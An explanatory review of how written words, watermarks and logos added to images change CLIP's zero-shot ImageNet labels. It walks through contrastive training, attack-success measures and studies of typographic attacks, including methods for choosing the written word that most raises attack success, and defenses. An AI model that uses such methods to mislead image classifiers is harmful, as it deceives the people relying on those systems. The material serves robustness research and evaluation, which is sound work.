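# How unrelated objects and text in an image affect CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet classification

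## How CLIP picks a label, and what a second item in the picture can change

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI published in 2021. It labels a picture by comparing it with short pieces of text, such as the names of possible objects, and picking the best match. It compares the whole picture, so an unrelated object, a written word or a watermark can change the label even when the main object is in plain view. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) tested a photograph of a chihuahua. CLIP's top label was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. When they wrote the word "pizza" over the photograph in eight places, the top label became "pizza", at 83.7%, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

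### Training on images and their captions

CLIP learned from images and their captions, whereas most earlier image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of classes. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They looked for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 search terms, mostly common words and English Wikipedia article titles, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each term.

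CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into a vector with the same number of entries. The picture's vector is called its image embedding. Both encoders rescale their vectors to length 1, so only direction matters. CLIP measures how well a picture and a text match by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

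CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch, the model computes the cosine of every image with every caption. This gives more than a billion combinations, but only 32,768 are real pairs. The training loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with all the captions in the batch as possible answers, does the same for each caption with the images as possible answers, and averages the two penalties. Small adjustments to both encoders then raise the cosines of the real pairs and lower those of the false pairs. This is called contrastive training, and a "CLIP-style" model is any model with an image encoder and a text encoder trained in roughly this way to give matching images and captions similar vectors.

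Radford and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it took three times as long to learn ImageNet's classes as a simpler model that predicted the words in no particular order. Replacing the simpler model's task with the contrastive one improved efficiency another fourfold. The contrastive task is easier because it only requires matching a whole text to a whole image. It also lets the model lower its loss by using anything visible that helps separate the right caption from the 32,767 wrong ones, whether or not it belongs to the main object.

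### From matching captions to choosing a class

A model that can match captions to pictures can also classify pictures without training on a benchmark's labelled images. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The model picks the class name that best fits the picture from the names of all the classes.

People using CLIP first put each class name into a prompt template, usually "A photo of a {label}." They do this because captions on the internet are seldom a single word and bare names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the machine called a crane and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues report that this template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over bare names, and that combining 80 different templates added another 3.5. *Less is More* (2023) describes combining them by averaging the 80 text vectors for each class and rescaling the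 average to length 1, so each class still has a single vector.

The image encoder then produces the image embedding *v*, and the model computes its cosine with the text vector of every class. It multiplies each cosine by a scale *s* and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total. For a class *c* with text vector *t_c*, the probability is

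p(c) = exp(s · cos(v, t_c)) / Σ_k exp(s · cos(v, t_k))

where the sum runs over all the candidate labels *k*. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. The scale is itself a product of training. It began at about 14 and ended at about 100 in CLIP, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues imposed because higher values made training unstable. It has no effect on which label comes first, but it turns small differences between cosines into large differences between probabilities.

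Small changes in cosine can change the label CLIP picks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are only two candidate labels, and a photograph of a chihuahua has a cosine of 0.27 with "A photo of a chihuahua." and 0.25 with "A photo of a pizza." Multiplied by 100, these become 27 and 25. The odds in favour of the chihuahua are *e* to the power of 2, or about 7 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Now suppose somebody writes "pizza" on the photograph, and this turns the image embedding slightly. The first cosine falls by 0.01 to 0.26 and the second rises by 0.03 to 0.28, so the odds are now about 7 to 1 in favour of the pizza.

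Written words do cause shifts of about this size. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) used one of OpenAI's released CLIP models to compare web images with their captions, before and after painting over the text visible in the images. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, painting over similar areas in the wrong places lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. Because the captions often repeated the visible words, the result gives an idea of how far words can move a cosine but does not measure how often a wrong word overturns an ImageNet label.

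Adding more candidate labels leaves the odds between any two of them as they were and spreads the probability more thinly. That is how a label can win with only 17.5%, as "Chihuahua" did, just ahead of "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3%. (Those percentages seem to come from a linear probe, a classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels on top of CLIP's image features, though Goh and colleagues also confirmed such attacks with the zero-shot procedure.)

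The list of candidate labels limits what CLIP's answer can reveal. Rohin Shah made this point in his Alignment Newsletter about another of the same team's examples, in which the model labelled an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The model had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet class, and "an apple with a note on it" was not one of the options. Shah thought it too strong to say that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, since its image embedding may well carry information about both. A reader then sent him informal demonstrations in which better prompts made such errors much rarer, and Shah took them as support. The demonstrations were a Twitter thread and a video, so they are weak evidence that better prompts help in general, but his point about the forced choice doesn't depend on them. A changed label shows only that a different text vector now matches the image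 embedding best, and the embedding may still carry information about the target.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is the usual benchmark for this kind of classification, in the version made for an annual recognition contest that began in 2010. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand with one of 1,000 object categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The organisers chose them so that none is a broader term for another, which is why the classes include "Chihuahua" but not "dog".

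Each photograph has exactly one correct label, even if it shows objects from several categories. The contest partly allowed for this by letting programs submit a list of categories for each image and scoring only the best match, so naming a second object did no harm. Studies of CLIP mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the most probable label is the correct one. Under this measure, an image counts as wrong if the model ranks a second object's label first.

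The dataset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). Since the test labels are not public, researchers generally measure accuracy on the validation images, which average fifty per class. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% without any training on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all the labelled training images. The correct class was among the model's five most probable labels for 95% of the images. So for nearly 20% of the images, the correct label ranked second to fifth, even with nothing added to the picture.

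### How the image encoder arrives at one vector

Radford and colleagues built eight CLIP models with two types of image encoder. Most later work on CLIP's internals is about one of these types, the vision transformer, which divides the image into a grid of square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image.

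All these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, an attention head computes how much weight to give every other position and copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The class token gathers information from the patches this way in each layer, and after the last layer a linear step turns it into the image embedding. Patches showing the dog's ear or a letter of the word "pizza" can influence the label only through what the attention heads carry to the class token.

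The other type of encoder is a ResNet, an older design that builds up a grid of features and has no class token. At the end of the network, an attention step computes a weighted sum over the positions in the grid. Goh and colleagues, who studied models of this type, note that this step must discard the spatial layout because the comparison with text needs a single vector. Both designs therefore produce one vector for the whole scene, not a separate one for the object that ImageNet's label names.

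### Measuring the effect of a distractor

The target is the object that the benchmark's label names. A distractor is an object or mark in the picture that is unrelated to that label. This definition excludes text that names the correct class, which can help CLIP. The Alignment Newsletter reports that when the researcher Stanislav Fort put handwritten stickers with the correct class name on images from CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten classes, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

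Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on the images without the distractor. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus the accuracy on the same images with the distractor, in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes or, in its targeted form, the share whose label changes to the class of the written word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) counts only images that the model labelled correctly beforehand, which keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks. Goh and colleagues used the targeted form and did not count an image as a success if the model had already given it the attack's label before they added the text.

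Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model labels 750 of 1,000 images correctly. When a written word is added to each image as a distractor, the model labels only 600 correctly, all from the original 750, and 120 of the 150 new errors match the written word. Accuracy has dropped by 15 points, but the attack success rate is 20% (150 of 750) and the targeted rate is 16% (120 of 750), so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

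### Objects, marks and words

Distractors can be objects, marks that are not class names, or readable words. Training on captions rewards a model for representing all three, though for somewhat different reasons.

Captions often mention more than one object, and a training batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs may well contain many dogs. If one caption mentions a dog beside a bicycle, the bicycle distinguishes the matching picture from the other pictures of dogs. An encoder that kept only the most prominent object would lose that information and do worse in training, even though ImageNet classification later requires only one object's label.

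Marks include logos, watermarks and symbols. Goh and colleagues looked for neurons, single units in the network, whose activity followed a recognisable topic, and found some for brands and one that detects watermarks. They argue that captioning pictures from the internet takes cultural knowledge as well as object recognition. For example, a caption for a photograph taken in a stadium will probably include the sport and perhaps the players' names. Logos help similarly with products. Watermarks may help because picture agencies stamp their images and may also caption them in a style of their own. Writing can also work as a mark. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script activated neurons for the corresponding regions of the world, but the team found no case in which a model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. The string "$$$" is a borderline case. OpenAI's account of the research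 describes a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to this string, which could make the model label a dog as a piggy bank.

The same account introduced the term "typographic attack" for adding readable text to a picture or scene so that the model labels it by the text, and described the attack as needing only pen and paper. Training on captions encourages a model to use the text in images, because captions often repeat it. For example, a model can match a book cover to a caption containing the book's title by matching the letters alone. Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software over nearly two billion images in LAION-2B, a public collection of images and captions from the web, and found text in about 55% of them. About 15% of all the words in the captions also appeared in the corresponding images, or 30% when they allowed for misspellings and recognition errors.

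These figures describe the training data for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, not OpenAI's own training set. They are also partly circular, because the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and a filter that favours captions matching the text in an image will keep more of them. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause. They trained new models with the same settings on different subsets of LAION-2B, and the models trained on captions that repeated the visible text became good at spotting words but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks.

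## Writing class names on ImageNet images

The most direct way to measure how a written word affects CLIP's ImageNet labels is to write a wrong class name on a photograph and classify it again. A few researchers have done this with pen and paper, but most add the text by computer so they can treat thousands of photographs the same way. The result depends heavily on the word and its placement.

### Setting up the test

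Most tests use photographs from ImageNet's validation set. If researchers use all 50,000, they can compare the accuracy drop with ordinary ImageNet results. If they keep only the photographs that a model already labels correctly, they test each model on a different and easier set. Wang, Zhao and Larson did this in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, which left them with 30,940 photographs. In a test with only 1,000 photographs, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

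Researchers also choose which word to write. If it is one of the candidate labels, they can count how often the model switches to that class. Wang and colleagues used only the 579 single-word ImageNet labels. Longer names need more room or smaller letters, so a test that mixes short and long names also varies how much of the image the text covers.

Larger letters are easier to make out after CLIP's software shrinks the photograph, often to 224 by 224 pixels, but they hide more of the picture. Text in the middle is likely to hide the target, while text near an edge can disappear if the software crops the photograph to a square. Placing the text at random evens out these effects over many photographs. With a fixed position, researchers know which patches contain letters, so *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) put text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs to look for the parts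 of the model that respond to writing.

Font and colour determine how well the letters stand out. Wang and colleagues used opaque yellow text in their attacks on CLIP. Repeating the word makes it more likely that at least one copy is legible against its background but also covers more of the picture, so a test with eight copies does not measure the effect of a single label.

Letters written on a photograph hide part of it, which could lower accuracy even if the model does not respond to the word. A blank patch of the same size in the same place controls for this. If accuracy falls as far with the patch as with the word, covering alone can explain the fall. The patch slightly overstates the effect of covering because it also hides the gaps between the letters.

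A nonsense string in the same font covers almost exactly as much of the image as a word of the same length. It also looks like writing, so it tests whether any text at all disturbs the model. The string should not resemble a class name, because CLIP sometimes responds to misspelled words. Writing the correct class name on the image tests whether covering part of the picture is the main problem, since accuracy would then fall here too.

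Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's accuracy is 70% on clean photographs, 67% with a blank patch, 64% with a nonsense string and 40% with a wrong class name. Covering part of the photograph then accounts for about 3 points of the 30-point drop, the presence of writing for another 3, and the particular word for the remaining 24. A rise to 85% with the correct class name would be further evidence that the model uses what the text spells.

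### The first experiments

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. When the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, he suggested trying to mislead it with words. Goh and colleagues first put handwritten labels with wrong names on several common objects, including the apple marked "iPod", and found that the labels often changed the ImageNet class CLIP predicted. These objects were too few to measure how often such attacks work, so the team automated the test.

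The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet validation images and a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder, which classified 74.2% of them correctly. Each attack placed the same text on every image, in one font style and at the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions. The experiment measured the targeted attack success rate.

The team found the texts "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking through the model for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular writing. These included multimodal neurons, which respond both to pictures of something and to its written name. The team found other texts, including "shark", "pizza" and "iPod", by searching ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked well as attacks. The following success rates come from linear probes.

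| Text written on the image | Class the attack aimed at | Pixels changed | Success rate with linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

If CLIP classified 95.4% of the images as "waste container", at most about 4.6% kept their correct label, so accuracy fell by at least 69 points. The same calculation gives a drop of at least 10 points for the dollar signs, though the actual drop may be larger because some images may have moved to other wrong classes.

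Covering parts of the photographs cannot explain these results. At the same eight positions, the word "trash" changed fewer pixels than "shark" or "meow" but succeeded far more often. Hiding parts of a thousand different photographs should also produce many different mistakes, but here nearly all the photographs moved to a single class.

These success rates are for a linear probe, not zero-shot classification. A linear probe has a fixed set of weights for each class, learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, and never uses the class's name. In zero-shot classification, writing "trash" would have to bring the image embedding closer to "A photo of a waste container." than to any of the other 999 texts. The team confirmed that attacks also work on the zero-shot classifier and found objects outside the laboratory that misled it, but success rates could be higher or lower than with the probe.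 The article also mentions a 97% success rate for its best attacks, but the classifier isn't named in that passage.

The words are also not typical, because the team had searched for ones that worked. The experiment shows how much well-chosen text can change CLIP's labels, but not what an arbitrary class name would do.

Goh and colleagues did report one kind of zero-shot test directly. They gave CLIP colour names printed in the wrong colour and had it classify the colour of the letters. Psychologists use such words to demonstrate the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate when the word and the colour don't match. CLIP can't take longer on a difficult image, but its error rate was very high.

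In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) tried many variations on single pictures, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the candidate labels. CLIP classified a green apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee, with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle", which is not a class name on its own, also produced "bee". Misspelled words still changed CLIP's classification of a golf ball, but when "Granny" became "Grannie" in a label, CLIP went back to an answer based on the picture.

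Other examples varied the size or color of the text. The word "bike" in small letters made CLIP less confident about a Model T car but didn't change its top label, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did. The words "meat loaf" overrode CLIP's label for an empty crossword puzzle, but they had to be much larger to do so when other words filled the background. On a picture of a French loaf, black letters changed the label but red letters did not.

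Noever and Noever also wrote a correct class name, "SPACE BAR", over a picture of a keyboard. This raised CLIP's confidence in that class, but when the letters looked like the keys around them, CLIP classified the image as "keyboard" instead. All of these are individual examples, and some change several things at once, such as both the word and the size of the letters in the Model T pictures. They are useful for deciding what to vary in a larger test, but not for estimating how often each effect occurs.

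### Choosing the wrong word

Later researchers built larger test sets in which the written word varies from image to image. The simplest rule for choosing the word is that it must name a class other than the image's own. Hufe and colleagues used this rule for ImageNet-100-typo, a version of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and wrote each class name at a random location in the image. Because the rule doesn't require the two classes to be similar, most of the words have little to do with the images they appear on.

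In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) also wrote incorrect class names on images from ImageNet and nine other classification datasets. The average accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder fell from 61.55% to 34.59%. The datasets range from photographs of pets to satellite images, so this average is not an estimate for ImageNet, where the model's accuracy on the original images was 62.02%.

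*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) introduces ImageNet-100-Text-D, a newer set of images generated with text in them using a prompt, rather than made by simply pasting letters onto photographs. This may make the writing look more like part of the scene, but a generated image could also differ from the original photograph in other ways, making it harder to attribute a changed label to the word. The paper credits the classes of this set and those of its clean comparison set to different sources, so anyone comparing accuracy on the two sets would first need to check that the classes match.

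ImageNet-Atr, which *Less is More* introduced, uses the class that a model is most likely to confuse with the correct one. Its makers ran OpenAI's CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on 1% of the 50,000 validation images and recorded its mistakes in a table *C*, where *C(c, c′)* is the number of images of class *c* that the model labelled as class *c′*. For each class *c* they then chose the word's class *c\** as follows:

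c\* = the class c′ ≠ c with the largest C(c, c′), if the model made any mistakes on class c

c\* = the class c′ ≠ c with the largest P(w_c) · P(w_c′), otherwise

*w_c* is the name of class *c*, and *P(w_c)* is its averaged text vector. The product in the second line is the cosine between the two names' vectors. Finally, they wrote the name of *c\** once at a random position on every validation image of class *c*.

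The second line probably determines the word for most classes. One per cent of the validation set is 500 images, or one for every two classes. The model labels about 68% of ImageNet images correctly, so it would make about 160 mistakes on a sample of that size. At most about 160 of the 1,000 classes could therefore get their word from an actual mistake, and the rest would get theirs from the similarity between class names.

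The accuracy of OpenAI's model fell from 68.35% on the original images to 31.65% on ImageNet-Atr, a drop of 36.7 points. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, which could be a coincidence or a mistake. But a drop this large is credible, because a model of the same size trained on LAION data fell by 37.6 points, from 66.99% to 29.35%. The similar drops also suggest that choosing the words with OpenAI's model did not make the set unusually hard for that model.

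Wang and colleagues instead matched words to individual photographs, using OpenCLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. They first wrote each of their 579 words on all 30,940 photographs, at the eight positions from Goh and colleagues' experiment. The words differed greatly in effect. They called a word highly effective if it changed the classification of more than 20% of the photographs to its own class, and minimally effective if it did so for less than 5%. All four words in Goh and colleagues' table far exceed 20%, although those results came from a different model and a linear probe.

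The result also depended on the photograph. The prediction was harder to change when the model had given the correct label a higher probability. Success also rose with the cosine similarity between the clean photograph's image embedding and the word's text vector, for both strong and weak words.

To compare ways of choosing words, Wang and colleagues took one photograph from each of 579 classes and gave each photograph a different word. They repeated this with five sets of photographs. One method assigned words at random, and another gave each photograph the remaining word with the highest cosine. The second method did much better. The paper's abstract gives a 21% increase in attack success, without specifying whether this is relative or in percentage points. Giving the strongest words to the photographs with the highest probabilities did about as well as assigning words at random, and giving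 those photographs the weakest words did worse.

Some of the best matches make sense to a person, such as "ballplayer" on a photograph of a baseball or "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, on a dragonfly. Others do not, such as "sidewinder", a kind of snake, which worked on a pizza. The cosine measures how close two things are for this particular model, and they need not be close in meaning.

Similar words also lowered accuracy more than random words did for InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images in words. The researchers asked it to choose between the correct class and the one written on the image. Random words lowered its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and words chosen with CLIP's cosine similarities lowered it from 63% to 39%. The nearly equal starting accuracies show that the similar classes were no harder to rule out before the text was added. But guessing would give 50%, so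 the model was not doing very well even on photographs without added text.

### Why the choice of word changes the result

A word written on an image changes CLIP's label only if it raises the written class's score above the correct class's. In an invented example, a photograph of a drake has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the text for "drake", 0.26 with "goose" and 0.18 with "pizza". Suppose that writing either wrong word on the photograph lowers the similarity for "drake" by 0.01 and raises the word's own by 0.05. Writing "goose" changes the label, because "goose" then scores 0.31 and "drake" 0.27. Writing "pizza" shifts the similarities by the same amounts, but "pizza" reaches only 0.23, so the label stays correct.

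An attacker may find it harder to separate similar class names because their text vectors point in similar directions. Turning the image embedding towards "goose" may also bring it closer to "drake". Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this usually matters less than the smaller starting gap between the two names' similarity to the image.

This is why ImageNet-Atr should produce a larger drop than a set with arbitrary wrong words, other things being equal, but the tests also differ in other ways. ImageNet-100-typo has only a tenth as many classes, so a model choosing among just those classes has fewer possible wrong answers. Wang and colleagues wrote the word eight times and counted only photographs that the model had labelled correctly, whereas ImageNet-Atr has one word per image and includes every validation image. The best evidence that word choice matters is therefore Wang and colleagues'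 comparison of random and similar words, which used the same model, photographs and text style.

However, it is harder to tell whether the text caused an error when the written class name is easily confused with the correct one. If a patch hides part of a drake, the model may well answer "goose" even without any text, because that was already its second choice. Covering part of the image is a much less plausible explanation for a switch to "pizza". Comparing against a blank patch is therefore more important when the class names are confusable than when they are unrelated.

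### A text sticker in the middle of the image

Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) ran a more recent test on SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model from Google. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, they placed a sticker with the name of a different class in the middle of ImageNet images. SigLIP 2 labelled 48.31% of the images correctly, and the researchers' own model, LIVE, labelled 51.48% correctly.

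LIVE starts from a SigLIP or SigLIP 2 model and adds a written instruction as a second input to the image encoder, so the same picture can produce different embeddings depending on the instruction. For the sticker test, the instruction was "Ignoring text, what is the object?" LIVE scored 3.17 points higher than SigLIP 2. Its training also included about 16.4 million questions and answers that Google's Gemini model generated from ImageNet's training images, so it had more direct exposure to ImageNet than a model trained only on web captions.

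The size of the accuracy drop is unclear because the comparison does not include SigLIP 2's accuracy without stickers. For a LIVE model of the same size, Mao and colleagues report 49.32% accuracy on clean images without an instruction and 68.18% with the best instruction they found, "Classify the main object." The difference between 68.18% and LIVE's 51.48% with stickers suggests a drop of about 17 points, but the two results come from different instructions and perhaps different versions of the model.

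The researchers also tested whether the models could name the text instead of the object, again using ImageNet images with another class's name on them. SigLIP 2 named the text correctly in 10.48% of cases and LIVE in 38.99%. If the images were similar to those in the sticker test, SigLIP 2 gave the correct class for about 48% of them and the written class for about 10%, which would leave roughly 41% with another wrong label. Many of these could be ordinary mistakes, but a sticker in the middle of a photograph could also hide the object. Repeating the test with a blank sticker would show how much of the error comes from the word.

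## Watermarks, logos and drawn marks

A mark that doesn't spell a class name can still change a model's label if it often appeared with one class in the training images. Suppose that one training photograph in 1,000 shows a cardboard box, and that a certain stamp appears on 20% of the box photographs and 0.1% of the others. The stamp is then 200 times as common on box photographs, so its presence raises the probability that a photograph shows a box from 0.1% to about 17%. A model can therefore lower its training loss by treating the stamp as evidence of a box, and it will still do so when someone adds the stamp to a photograph of a goldfish.

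Classifiers often use evidence other than the object itself. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the score that VGG16, an older image classifier, gives to the class "basketball". The ball contributed to the score, but so did the court and the players' outfits and faces.

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) studies a controlled version of the problem in chest X-rays. The researchers gave each of five labels an arbitrary symbol and stamped symbols on 90% of the training images. Nine in ten of the stamped images got the symbols of the labels that applied to them, and the rest got the symbols of the labels that did not. For each label, the researchers made two test sets, one with its symbol on the images that had the label and one with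 its symbol on the images that did not. A model that relies on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second. The paper concludes that self-supervision on images and text reduces this reliance, which suggests that CLIP-style training may weaken such associations.

A mark can also affect the label because the model reads it, and changing the mark can distinguish this from co-occurrence. If the model reads the mark, a different word in the same style should push the label towards a different class. If it has learned only that marks of this kind occur with a class, a new word or random characters should still push the label towards that class. A script that the model cannot read is another useful test, because any pull towards a particular class must then come from co-occurrence.

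Logos are harder to sort into text or objects, since many contain the brand's name. Changing the letters while keeping the shape and colours would show which part affects CLIP's prediction.

### Cardboard boxes with Chinese watermarks

The best-known case on ImageNet is the class "carton". *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the carton training photographs have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, classified only 48% of these validation photographs correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

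Li and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score, and found that ResNet-50 relied on the area of the watermark. But the box is usually in the same area as the watermark, so the maps alone don't show which of the two the model used. They think this may be why earlier work missed the problem. However, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, also credit the discovery to Christopher Anders and colleagues, who used explanation methods to find such cues.

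Adding a watermark to photographs that don't have one is a better test. For ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle of every ImageNet validation image, in half-transparent white. The six characters span almost the full width of a 224-pixel-wide image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. On the 50 carton photographs, its accuracy rose by 40 points, which means it classified 20 more of them correctly.

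The watermark says nothing about boxes, which already counts against reading. Li and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50:

| Watermark text | Script | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Rise in accuracy on carton photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shortcut", three times | Chinese | 26.6 | 40 |
| "one two three four five six" | Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| "shortcut", twice | Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
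| "shortcut" | Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |
| "shortcut" | Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |
| "shortcut" | Latin | 6.4 | 8 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | Latin | 5.5 | 4 |

The same word raised accuracy on cartons by 4 to 40 points, depending on the script, and a quite different Chinese text raised it by 22 points. The look of the characters therefore matters more than their meaning. Li and colleagues suggest that the Chinese numerals have less effect because their shapes are simpler and less like the watermarks in the training photographs.

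The overall drop in accuracy doesn't reliably show how strongly CLIP associates a mark with cartons. The Arabic word lowered accuracy more than the Chinese numerals did, but produced a gain of only two carton photographs, compared with eleven for the numerals. Some of the drop must have another cause, such as the mark covering part of the picture.

### Other classes that respond to Chinese characters

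Bykov and colleagues asked whether "carton" was the only class affected. They started with 1,000 ImageNet images, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four copies of each remaining image. They added a random string of seven symbols at a random position in each copy, using Chinese characters in one, Latin letters in another, Hindi characters in the third and digits in the fourth. Random strings do not name anything, so a preference for one class is unlikely to come from CLIP reading the text.

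They then tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, none of them CLIP-style. For each class, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked image would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher, and a value of 1 means every watermarked image scores higher than every clean one.

Chinese characters produced much higher values than the other three kinds of symbol. Besides "carton", they raised the scores of classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with writing. The classes that responded most to the other symbols, such as "web site" and "book jacket", do have a connection. Book jackets usually carry text, so a model could associate the two without being able to read. Chinese characters also lowered the scores of some classes, so a watermark can make a model less likely to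 choose a label.

In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese characters. The watermark may not be able to make the model predict every one of these classes, because a class's score can rise on every image and still stay far below the highest score.

The association can also carry over to new tasks. Bykov and colleagues trained a new final layer on the features of one network, DenseNet-161, for a different set of 256 classes. Some of the new classes also responded to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most strongly to the characters greatly reduced this effect, and leaving out up to 10% did not significantly affect accuracy.

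### Zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-W

Zero-shot CLIP models never learn from ImageNet's labels, so they could have escaped the carton association. However, Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection behind several open CLIP models. They tested four zero-shot models on ImageNet-W:

| Image encoder | Training data | Clean accuracy | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Rise in accuracy on carton photographs (points) | Rise in average "carton" probability, all photographs (points) |
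|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | 4.9 | 12 | 0.03 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | 3.6 | 16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 76.6% | 3.8 | 12 | 0.02 |

The watermark affects zero-shot CLIP, but much less than it affects ResNet-50. The average drop across all the models in Li and colleagues' main comparison, most of which had trained on ImageNet's labels, was 10.7 points.

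The last column shows that "carton" can account for very little of CLIP's drop in accuracy. OpenAI's model lost about 2,200 correct answers, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points. Over 50,000 photographs, that adds up to five "carton" answers at 100% probability. A label can win with a lower probability, but even at 10% each, the total would be enough for only 50 answers. For the LAION-400M model, the rise is equivalent to about 15 answers at 100%, and nearly half of it comes from the 50 photographs that do show cartons. For ResNet-50, it is equivalent to about 3,800 answers at 100%, compared with about 13,000 correct answers lost.

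Training on ImageNet's labels seems to make the association strong. A classifier the same size as the ViT-H/14 CLIP model, fine-tuned on those labels, lost 3.5 points on ImageNet-W, almost the same as CLIP's 3.6. But its average "carton" probability rose by 0.43 points, about 14 times as much as CLIP's.

The watermark did help CLIP recognize real cartons, though the gains of 12 to 16 points amount to only six to eight photographs. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images with only ten cartons, and two of the four models gained nothing. The average probability of "carton" on those ten photographs still rose in all four models, by between 4 and 19 points. These results suggest that CLIP weakly associates the watermark with cartons, which can change a close decision on a photograph of a box but rarely makes CLIP classify other objects as cartons.

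The rest of CLIP's drop in accuracy needs another explanation. The characters cover part of the picture, and testing a blank, half-transparent band in their place would measure the effect of this. The characters may also move the image embedding closer to those of texts that suit Chinese websites or documents, since Goh and colleagues found a neuron for Chinese script. Li and colleagues' comparison of scripts would help test this, but they ran it only on ResNet-50.

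### Watermarks that spell a class

A watermark can also be a typographic attack in faint letters. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also calls its watermark test ImageNet-W, but its transparent watermarks are readable English words, such as "husky" on photographs of cats and "church" on photographs of goldfish. A model that has learned to read could respond to these words even if no such watermark appeared in its training images.

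Zaigrajew and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 (which learned from images without captions) on ten ImageNet classes. They trained a small classifier on top of each model's image embeddings, so the test was not zero-shot. They also picked the combinations of word and class that did the most damage, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of an ordinary word.

They report that DINOv2 was robust to the watermarks, while CLIP and SigLIP were sensitive to text. The ability to read would explain this difference, since DINOv2 was trained without captions and could not have learned to read from them. But Chinese watermarks greatly harmed ResNet-50's performance, and it was also trained without captions. DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP also differ in size and training data, so captions may not be the only reason for the difference.

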